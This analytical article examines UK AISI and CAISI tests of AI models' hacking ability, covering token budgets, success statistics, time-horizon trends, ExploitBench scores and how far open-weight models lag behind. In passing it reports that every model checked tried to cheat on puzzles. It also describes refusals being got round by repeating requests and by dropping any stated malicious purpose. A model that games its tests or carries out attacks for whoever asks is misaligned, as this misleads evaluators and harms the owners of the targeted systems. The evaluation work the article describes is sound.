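The first Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were still making progress as they approached AISI's cap of 100 million tokens, so their scores would probably have been higher with a larger budget. A much smaller budget would certainly have lowered them. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens. At the 10-million-token limit that AISI used for some older models, Mythos Preview would have scored zero out of ten. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by splitting a 100-million-token budget into ten attempts of 10 million tokens each.

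A minimum in the tens of millions of tokens is roughly what the attack's length would suggest. For 78 of its own puzzles and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person an hour typically needed millions of tokens, and the number grew roughly in proportion to the human time. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours. The relationship is loose, but it means that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first.

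More tokens eventually stop helping. McFadyen and colleagues checked whether each model was still improving when it reached the cap by measuring the gain from the last doubling of the budget:

*g* = (*y*(cap) − *y*(cap/2)) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Here *y* is the average percentage of the attack completed with a given number of tokens. Dividing by log₁₀ 2, which is about 0.3, converts the gain from a doubling in tokens into the equivalent gain from a tenfold increase. They treat a model as having levelled off if *g* is below one percentage point. On The Last Ones, three of the five models they examined were still improving at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, had levelled off at a low score, and the newer Mythos Preview at a high one.

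The finding for Mythos Preview rests on five runs. One extra step in one run would have raised the average by 1/160, or 0.6 percentage points, and *g* to about 2. So *g* could be below one only if no run made progress between 50 and 100 million tokens. Some had presumably finished by then. The rest were stuck, and a bigger budget might not have helped. The AI Security Institute's expectation in May that performance would keep improving beyond 100 million tokens therefore fits the first Mythos Preview better than the newer one.

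### The capture-the-flag scores

Token budgets probably also explain why Mythos Preview did better on harder capture-the-flag tasks. In April it solved about 85% of apprentice-level tasks and about 93% of practitioner-level ones, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. AISI's token limit was 20 times higher for the practitioner tasks.

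On expert tasks, which also had the higher limit, Mythos Preview scored 73%. About two weeks later, AISI published an average of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 alongside 68.6% for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5's score is therefore slightly below Mythos Preview's in the first announcement but slightly above it in the second. Neither difference means much, because the margins of error are probably much larger. OpenAI's system card gives an earlier GPT-5.5 score on these tasks as 66.7%, plus or minus 15.9 percentage points. With a margin of about that size, GPT-5.5's 71.4% could be anywhere from 55% to 87%, and Mythos Preview's 68.6% from 53% to 85%.

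The margins of error also show how few tasks there were. According to the same card, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five tries, plus or minus 12.9 points, which matches the standard formula for 19 tasks out of 21. The other scores are also consistent with 21 tasks. Five tries at each makes 105 attempts, so scores of 71.4% and 68.6% correspond to 75 and 72 successes, a lead of three for GPT-5.5.

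If AISI used the same 21 tasks for the earlier announcement, 73% would be 77 successes in 105 attempts, and Mythos Preview's later score would be five successes lower. AISI may have rerun the tasks, changed some of them or corrected the marking. The difference is well inside the margin of error.

AISI also reported that GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in less than 11 minutes, using $1.73 of computing. The task had taken an expert about 12 hours, which would cost about £600 at £50 an hour. This was a single, self-contained puzzle, so it is weak evidence about the model's average performance. But The Last Ones requires reverse engineering, a skill the March models lacked, so a model that can do it has one fewer obstacle to completing the simulation.

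### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible rates, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate 95% of the time. The textbook method adds and subtracts about two standard errors from the observed rate. It works badly for small samples. In OpenAI's system card, for example, it gives an impossible upper limit of 103.4% (90.5% plus 12.9 points).

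Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried several methods on simulated test results, with samples as small as three. The textbook intervals missed the true rate too often. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for *k* successes in *n* attempts is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p̂* is *k*/*n* and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. It gives these ranges for the results on The Last Ones:

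| Model and report | Successes in 10 attempts | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, OpenAI's system card | 1 | 2% to 40% |
| GPT-5.5, end of April | 2 | 6% to 51% |
| Mythos Preview, April; GPT-5.5, May | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 | 31% to 83% |

All four ranges overlap, but two models can differ even when their ranges overlap. Fisher's exact test is a more direct comparison. It gives the probability that two equally good models would get results at least this far apart, taking the total number of successes as fixed and counting the ways to divide them between the models. The two versions of Mythos Preview had nine successes in 20 attempts. Equally good models would split those 6–3, or more unevenly, 37% of the time. The newer Mythos Preview had six successes and GPT-5.5 had two, and equally good models would get a split at least that uneven 17%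 of the time.

The first Mythos Preview succeeded three times and Opus 4.6 never did, but even that difference would arise by chance 21% of the time. Of these comparisons with Opus 4.6, only the newer Mythos Preview's six successes to none are hard to attribute to luck, because chance would produce that difference about 1% of the time.

Each model was still probably a real improvement on the one before. Counting only completed attacks ignores most of the information in each run, and the first Mythos Preview also completed six more steps on average than Opus 4.6. The newer version finished a second range that the earlier one had failed to finish. But ten attempts are too few to measure the size of each improvement. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, AISI would need about 42 attempts with each model. Distinguishing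 20% from 30% would take nearly 300 each, or up to 30 billion tokens per model.

This uncertainty also affects cost estimates. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model, according to The Decoder. If it used tokens as Opus 4.6 did, an attempt would cost about £325 instead of £65. Three successes in ten would then mean about £1,080 per success, but with a success rate anywhere in the interval of 11% to 60%, the figure could be from £540 to £3,000. A human attacker charging £50 an hour for 20 hours would cost £1,000, so it isn't clear whether the first Mythos Preview was cheaper. The newer version probably was, at an estimated £540 per success, with a range of about £390 to £1,040. The figures for both versions are somewhat too high, since successful runs can stop early.

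### AISI's conclusions

UK AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, once it had access to the network. AISI was more cautious about GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's system card, saying that one success "may indicate" a similar ability. In the card, weak defences meant no active defenders, minimal monitoring and a slow response to incidents.

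The words "at least" are needed because the tests could not show how much better defended a network would have to be to stop these models. Some evidence suggests that good defences would have made a difference. The security firm Irregular tested GPT-5.5 separately and found that the model lacked skill in operational security, which includes avoiding detection. Irregular expected this to limit the model's use in real attacks. UK AISI said that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it planned new ones with monitoring and real-time response.

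AISI also thought that the models' hacking skill might be a by-product of general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding. Digital Watch reports that, if so, AISI expected further increases could follow quickly. Developers would not easily prevent them, since leaving hacking out of a model's training wouldn't be enough. The results are consistent with this view, because competing companies produced models of similar ability within weeks, and a 32-step attack requires skills that developers improve for other reasons, such as keeping track of a long task and recovering from mistakes.

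But both companies offer their models to defenders, and the results would look the same if they had deliberately trained those models on security work. AISI tests finished models, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations. Comparing versions of one model trained with and without security material would be more informative, but a developer would have to build those versions.

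## How AISI measures the pace of progress

AISI also estimates how fast models are improving, using the cyber time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. The estimate uses AISI's "narrow" tasks, which are self-contained puzzles, and excludes The Last Ones and Cooling Tower.

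### Calculating a time horizon

AISI first measures or estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each puzzle. A model then attempts the puzzles, using up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI records how often it succeeds.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length. UK AISI took its method from METR. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes METR's version as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human completion time, which has the general form

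ln(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*.

Here *P* is the probability that the model completes a task that takes an expert time *t*, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Both *a* and *b* vary from model to model. A higher *b* means that the odds of success fall more steeply as tasks get longer.

At an 80% success rate the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is the value of *t* at which the left-hand side equals ln 4:

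*t*₈₀ = *e*^((*a* − ln 4) ÷ *b*).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, which had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This means that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble the puzzles in AISI's suite. The model itself may take more or less time.

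Sonnet 4.5 could also solve some longer puzzles, but less reliably. Suppose each doubling in length halved its odds of success. Its success rate would fall from 80% (odds of 4 to 1) at 16 minutes to 67% (2 to 1) at 32 minutes and 50% (even odds) at 64 minutes. It would then have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes and a 50% horizon of 64 minutes, so two horizons are comparable only if they use the same success rate.

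AISI's posts outline this calculation but don't give enough detail to repeat it. In its May 2026 post on the pace of progress, AISI gives the token limit, the success rate and the length of the longest puzzle (12 hours), and explains that it calculated the error bars by redrawing the tasks and runs at random 1,000 times. A post from around the start of July adds that AISI uses a "penalised" logistic fit, which avoids extreme values of *a* and *b* when there is little data. Neither post lists the fitted values, the strength of the penalty or the expert time for each puzzle.

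### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure progress, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*d* ÷ *T*).

*H*₀ is the horizon at the start of the period, *d* is the number of months since then, and *T* is the doubling time. Over a year the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12 ÷ *T*), which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and 5.9 for one of 4.7 months. After two years, a one-hour horizon would reach 8 hours at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

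The 8-month estimate dates from November 2025. UK AISI reported that the 50% horizon had risen from under ten minutes at the start of 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It called 8 months an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. One possible reason is that AISI tested updated versions of some older models but dated them by their original release. If the updates had improved those models, they would appear stronger than they were at release, and growth since then would appear slower than it was.

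The 4.7-month estimate followed in February 2026. It covers progress since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem step by step. The AI Security Institute describes the change from 8 months as an acceleration, but the two estimates cover different periods. Progress may have sped up in late 2024 rather than between November and February, with the 8-month estimate averaging the faster progress with the slower years before it.

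Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found a similar pattern in its own cyber tests, which involved ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm measured a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both of AISI's trends. In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It had published no newer doubling time by late November, though its July post shows how much the existing estimate depends on the token limit.

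### How the token limit changes the answer

AISI acknowledges that its limit of 2.5 million tokens is low, since its cyber ranges allow 100 million. It chose the low limit to keep results comparable over time. Without a limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

Because AISI limits the token budget, the horizons understate what models can do. In July AISI estimated that raising the budget to 50 million tokens would lengthen the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the same sevenfold increase would take about 13 months. AISI's longest puzzle in May was 12 hours, so unless it had since added longer ones, the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks tested.

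The larger budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the lower budget were 4.7 months, it would be 2.9 months at the higher one, which means growing 17-fold in a year instead of 5.9-fold. The actual doubling time could be even shorter, since some of these models beat the 4.7-month trend.

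A model that learned to solve the same puzzles with fewer tokens would also get a longer horizon under the tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, even if it couldn't solve anything new. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer tokens on AISI's cyber puzzles, but also solved harder puzzles and succeeded more consistently. The growth in the horizon reflects all three improvements. Lower token use still matters to attackers because they pay for the tokens.

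### Running out of hard puzzles

Only six of AISI's puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, so AISI needs to see models fail at long tasks to locate it. With almost no failures, the data give a rough minimum for the horizon but barely limit how long it could be, so AISI gives both models error bars that extend very far upwards.

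Even the minimum is uncertain. If the six puzzles are a random sample of all puzzles of that length, a model that can reliably solve 80% of such puzzles would solve all six in 26% of samples, and one that can reliably solve only 61% would do so in 5%. More attempts at the same six puzzles wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, and neither would AISI's method of redrawing tasks at random, since it never adds a puzzle harder than those already in the suite.

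METR has had the same problem with software tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had more long tasks than AISI, but only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had human timings.

More long puzzles would help, but timing each one takes an expert a day or more. AISI's suite had grown to 96 tasks by July, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI uses a subset of 70 for comparisons with older models, and only eight of those are at expert level. It has also built harder ranges, but the horizon calculation doesn't include them.

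### Errors in the human times

The expert times are a weak point because AISI estimated most of them and has only a few timings for its six longest puzzles. But if all the times were too long or too short by the same factor, every horizon would be wrong by that factor, while the doubling time would not change.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable, and would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another.

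An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the doubling time. If AISI's 15-minute puzzles really take 15 minutes but its 8-hour puzzles take only 4 hours, progress from the shorter puzzles to the longer ones would look like five doublings when it was only four. An apparent doubling time of 4.7 months would then actually be 5.9 months. ErnestScribbler could not rule out this kind of bias in METR's data. Such a bias could arise if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks.

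The time a task takes a person is an imperfect guide to how difficult a model finds it. The reverse-engineering puzzle that GPT-5.5 solved in minutes takes a person about 12 hours. On 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, UK AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors. Shortcuts can also distort the result, because a model that finds one through an eight-hour puzzle gets credit for the full eight hours. Every model that UK AISI checked for cheating had tried to cheat.

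Each doubling of the time horizon does not necessarily represent an equal gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks that took people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that took 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If cyber puzzles behave the same way, some of the early growth in AISI's horizons was easy, but this would not explain the more recent growth beyond 30 minutes.

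The AI Security Institute replies that timing people is still a more objective way to measure difficulty than the alternatives. Because it had only a few models, it also checked whether its trend depended on any one of them. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months, or growth of 7.6 to 5.3 times a year. This is good evidence that no single model produced the trend up to February. But the puzzles, human times and token limit stayed the same throughout the check, and the July results show that changing the token limit alone can move the trend by more than this range.

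### Comparison with METR

AISI's other reply is that independent data show a similar pace. From METR's results, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon on software tasks since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Another researcher had earlier applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks and estimated in June 2025 that the doubling time was roughly 5 months (Peters, 2025, *Extending cyber task horizons*).

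METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is shorter. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
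|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, June 2025 | Cyber | 50% | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AI Security Institute, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | Cyber | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's results, calculated by AISI in May 2026 | Software | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Mostly software | 50% | 3.6 months | 10 times |

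METR's figure of 3.6 months includes newer models, while AISI's 4.7 months stops before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the difference doesn't show that models are improving faster at software than at hacking. The estimates broadly agree, which is reassuring because the groups used different tasks and timed different people. But they tested many of the same models with much the same method, so a flaw in that method could affect all of the estimates.

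### Puzzles and whole attacks

Puzzles don't test whether a model can find its way through a network and link weaknesses on different machines, so a model with a long horizon on puzzles may not be able to carry out an equally long attack. AISI leaves its ranges out of the horizon calculation because it had only two in May.

GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest puzzles on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, but finished the 20-hour attack on The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million. Models with similar puzzle scores can also differ in how far they get through an attack. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 on the puzzles but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. When models stalled on The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the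 ability to carry out a long plan.

Extending the exponential curve to, say, 40 hours therefore wouldn't reliably show when models will be able to complete a 40-hour attack. The AI Security Institute says the curve is not a prediction, and that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any particular level of ability or how it will perform against defended systems. The doubling time is more useful for judging how quickly test results go out of date. At 4.7 months per doubling, the leading models' horizon on these puzzles becomes 2.4 times as long in six months.

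## The joint US and UK test of an open-weight model

The models that finished The Last Ones in spring 2026 were all closed, meaning their developers kept the model files private and decided who could use them. In July, CAISI and AISI reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had finished it too. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July and was about to publish its weights, the files that let anyone run a model on their own machines.

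UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the strongest open-weight model in June and reached step 11. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

K3's one complete run raised its average. Its nine failed runs averaged about 15 steps, so on most attempts it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.6. If two models were equally good, a gap as large as one success against six would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and one against seven about 2%. The difference in average steps makes chance an even less likely explanation.

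The agencies do not specify who ran which test. The Last Ones is AISI's, and CAISI had used the other test, ExploitBench, on GLM-5.2 earlier that month, so AISI may have run the first and CAISI the second. The agencies ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3’s hosting setup", which they don't describe. CAISI normally downloads an open-weight model and runs it on servers it controls, but Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights when the assessment came out on 23 July, which probably explains part of the limitation.

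### ExploitBench

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether a model can write one for a known flaw. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets a short description of the flaw, a vulnerable copy of V8 and the repair Google later made. It then has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. An attacker would be in a similar position after a software update came out, when many people had yet to install it.

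Many earlier tests counted a crash as success, although crashing a program is far easier than taking it over. ExploitBench instead awards up to 16 flags in five tiers:

| Tier | What the model must do | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (easiest) | Reach the flawed code | 2 |
| 4 | Trigger the flaw | 3 |
| 3 | Control memory inside V8's protective sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | Get at memory outside the sandbox | 5 |
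| 1 (hardest) | Take over the program | 2 |

The last flag is for arbitrary code execution, meaning the attacker can make the program run any code they like. A computer checks every flag. For the two easiest tiers, it checks which code ran and whether the flawed and repaired copies of V8 behave differently. For the harder tiers, it uses random values that change each round, so a model can't pass just by reporting success.

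In Lee and Brumley's own tests, eight public models nearly always reached the flawed code, and the better ones often triggered the flaw. Of the eight, only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, and it did so on just one flaw and only with OpenAI's own scaffold. Claude Mythos Preview achieved it on 18 of the 41 flaws, at an average cost of $204 per attempt.

CAISI's score is the percentage of all flags captured. K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. A model that triggered every flaw but got no further would capture 5 of 16 flags, or 31%, so K3's score could come almost entirely from the two easiest tiers.

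The model could take over a whole simulated company despite this record because the weaknesses in The Last Ones are mostly ordinary ones, such as reused passwords, which let an intruder log in without having to break a browser.

The joint assessment charts its 95% confidence intervals but doesn't give their values. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from earlier in July, gives standard errors, and the first four intervals here extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result. The last two are estimates that assume the joint test had the same design as the earlier one.

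| Model and report | ExploitBench score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, CAISI | 21.4% | 19.6% to 23.2% |
| Opus 4.8, CAISI | 38.1% | 35.9% to 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5, CAISI | 40.7% | 38.5% to 42.9% |
| Mythos Preview, CAISI | 57.2% | 55.0% to 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, joint assessment | 24.4% | 22.5% to 26.3% |
| Kimi K3, joint assessment | 32.2% | 30.1% to 34.3% |

These intervals are probably too narrow. CAISI's standard errors match the formula √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) with *n* = 1,968, which is 41 flaws times 16 flags times three attempts. That formula assumes the 1,968 results are independent, but a model that can't trigger a flaw can't capture the later flags either, and it will often get stuck at the same place on all three attempts. Under the most pessimistic assumption, that each flaw provides only one all-or-nothing result, K3's margin of error would be 14 points either way. K3 would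 still be far below the US average, but its lead over GLM-5.2 would be much less certain on this test alone.

Even with zero successes in 41, K3's true rate of arbitrary code execution on flaws like these could be as high as 7%.

The US average is hard to interpret because the agencies don't name the models in it, as Shen (2026) also noted in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. At 76.2%, it is well above Mythos Preview's 57.2%, the best score in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report. A change in the test probably doesn't explain the gap, since GLM-5.2's score rose by only three points. The average therefore probably includes newer models, and K3 would look considerably better beside GPT-5.5.

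### What open weights change

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, close accounts, fix known jailbreaks, or withdraw the model. These measures all depend on controlling access, and AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses that control permanently.

K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacking the simulated network. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for the same kind of work without stating a malicious purpose. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused one of AISI's puzzles, so AISI repeated the request until it complied.

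A developer can still act before it publishes a model's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, its next model, because of the cyber risk, and at first gave access only to selected security partners. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that Moonshot said it had reduced the offensive cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. In December, AISI found that K3.1 Pro refused none of its cyber tasks and performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, so either the reduction was small or the original model was even stronger.

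AISI estimated that, at developers' advertised prices, an attempt using 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far through The Last Ones as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Those prices are for a service that charges by use. People who run a model themselves pay for the hardware however much they use it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. At one byte per parameter, holding it in memory would take about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips, so few individuals could run it at home. They could rent servers, and the cost per attempt would depend on how many attempts they ran at once. Suppose suitable servers cost $80 an hour and an attempt takes five hours. A single attempt would cost $400, but if the servers could handle twenty at once without slowing down, each would cost $20.

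When attempts are cheap, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its failures go unnoticed, nine attempts give a 61% chance of at least one success, about the same as one attempt by a model with a 60% success rate.

### The lag behind closed models

The lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that is about as good. On The Last Ones, K3's average number of steps falls between those of two closed models UK AISI had tested, Opus 4.6 (16) and the first Mythos Preview (22). Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so K3 was three to five months behind. Comparing the first completed attacks gives a similar lag of 100 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to K3's release.

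AISI made its own estimate of the lag shortly before the K3 results came out, using GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI's puzzles | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
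| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI's puzzles | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The Last Ones | Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | 3 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI's newer ranges | Mythos 5, June 2026 | 4 months |

K3 was only a few months behind the closed models, but they had improved so much in those months that K3 was more than 11 steps short of the best. In July, AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would make the same jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

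The Decoder suggested that Moonshot might have trained K3 largely on the outputs of Anthropic's models, as a White House adviser had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have taught K3 little about attacks, which would explain why it did better on general tests than on cyber ones. Lebovic (2026) had already argued in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that models trained on other models' outputs are no longer consistently inferior, and gave the cyber skills of an earlier GLM model as an example.

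Developers can also teach these skills directly. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of the leading US models. But CyberGym mainly tests whether a model can make a program crash, and GLM-5.3 was behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench.

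Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are stronger evidence that open-weight models can repeat the jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests on three new ranges with better security than The Last Ones, and concludes that the lag has "broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on the easiest range and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range. With so few successes, either model could be considerably better than the other.

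Each of K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42. If the failed attempts cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success.

### How CAISI compares models

CAISI's estimates of the lag cover more than hacking. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models, based on nine tests in five subjects. To combine tests of different difficulty, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. The probability that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* is

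*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*θ* − *δ*))).

CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead means 14 times the odds. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80% of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 22% of the time.

The method lets CAISI compare models that were given different tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. The agencies had to estimate K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, so their estimate has a wider confidence interval than those for the other models. K3's success on The Last Ones indicates that it might be better at other parts of an attack than its exploit-writing suggests.

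The choice of tests can matter as much as the statistics. On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as good as US models released two months earlier. CAISI says it fixed its own set of tests before seeing the results, and it included some that are not public, so developers can't train on them. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

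Another objection is that a model may do worse on an evaluator's servers than on its developer's. Wrong settings can weaken it, and so can quantization, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the same quantization that Z.ai appears to use, followed Z.ai's recommended settings, and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics tests. This is a sensible check, but short exam questions might not reveal a fault that appears only after hundreds of steps.

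Prompts also affect scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. On ExploitBench, CAISI used automatic reminders that tell a model to submit its work or keep going. Lee and Brumley had found that GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 13 flaws without such reminders and 22 with them. The number for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because of technical failures. Giving every model the same instructions can therefore favour some of them. But Mythos Preview was the only model in that comparison to achieve arbitrary code execution, with or without reminders, so prompting probably does not explain a difference as large as the one between K3 and the US models.

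Token budgets raise a similar problem, because a model that writes more at each step uses up its budget sooner. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens counts all tokens equally, including the record that the scaffold resends at every step. CAISI uses a weighted count on its hacking puzzles, in which output counts in full, new input at 23%, and all input, new or repeated, at a further 2%. A run with one million tokens of output, one million of new input and 98 million of repeated input would count as 100 million for AISI but only 3.2 million for CAISI. To check whether its lower limit on the puzzles had distorted the lag, AISI raised that limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not adapt its setup to them.

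CAISI's duty to represent US interests is also a political reason to want confirmation from elsewhere. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the best US model solved over 20% more of the cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The US commerce secretary responded by calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

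But others have reached similar conclusions about the newer models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and AISI found the same on its puzzles. The security firm Irregular agreed in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, although it found GLM-5.2 less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as substantially more reliable on long tasks, but neither model solved anything in the firm's hardest set.

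## Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted attack route

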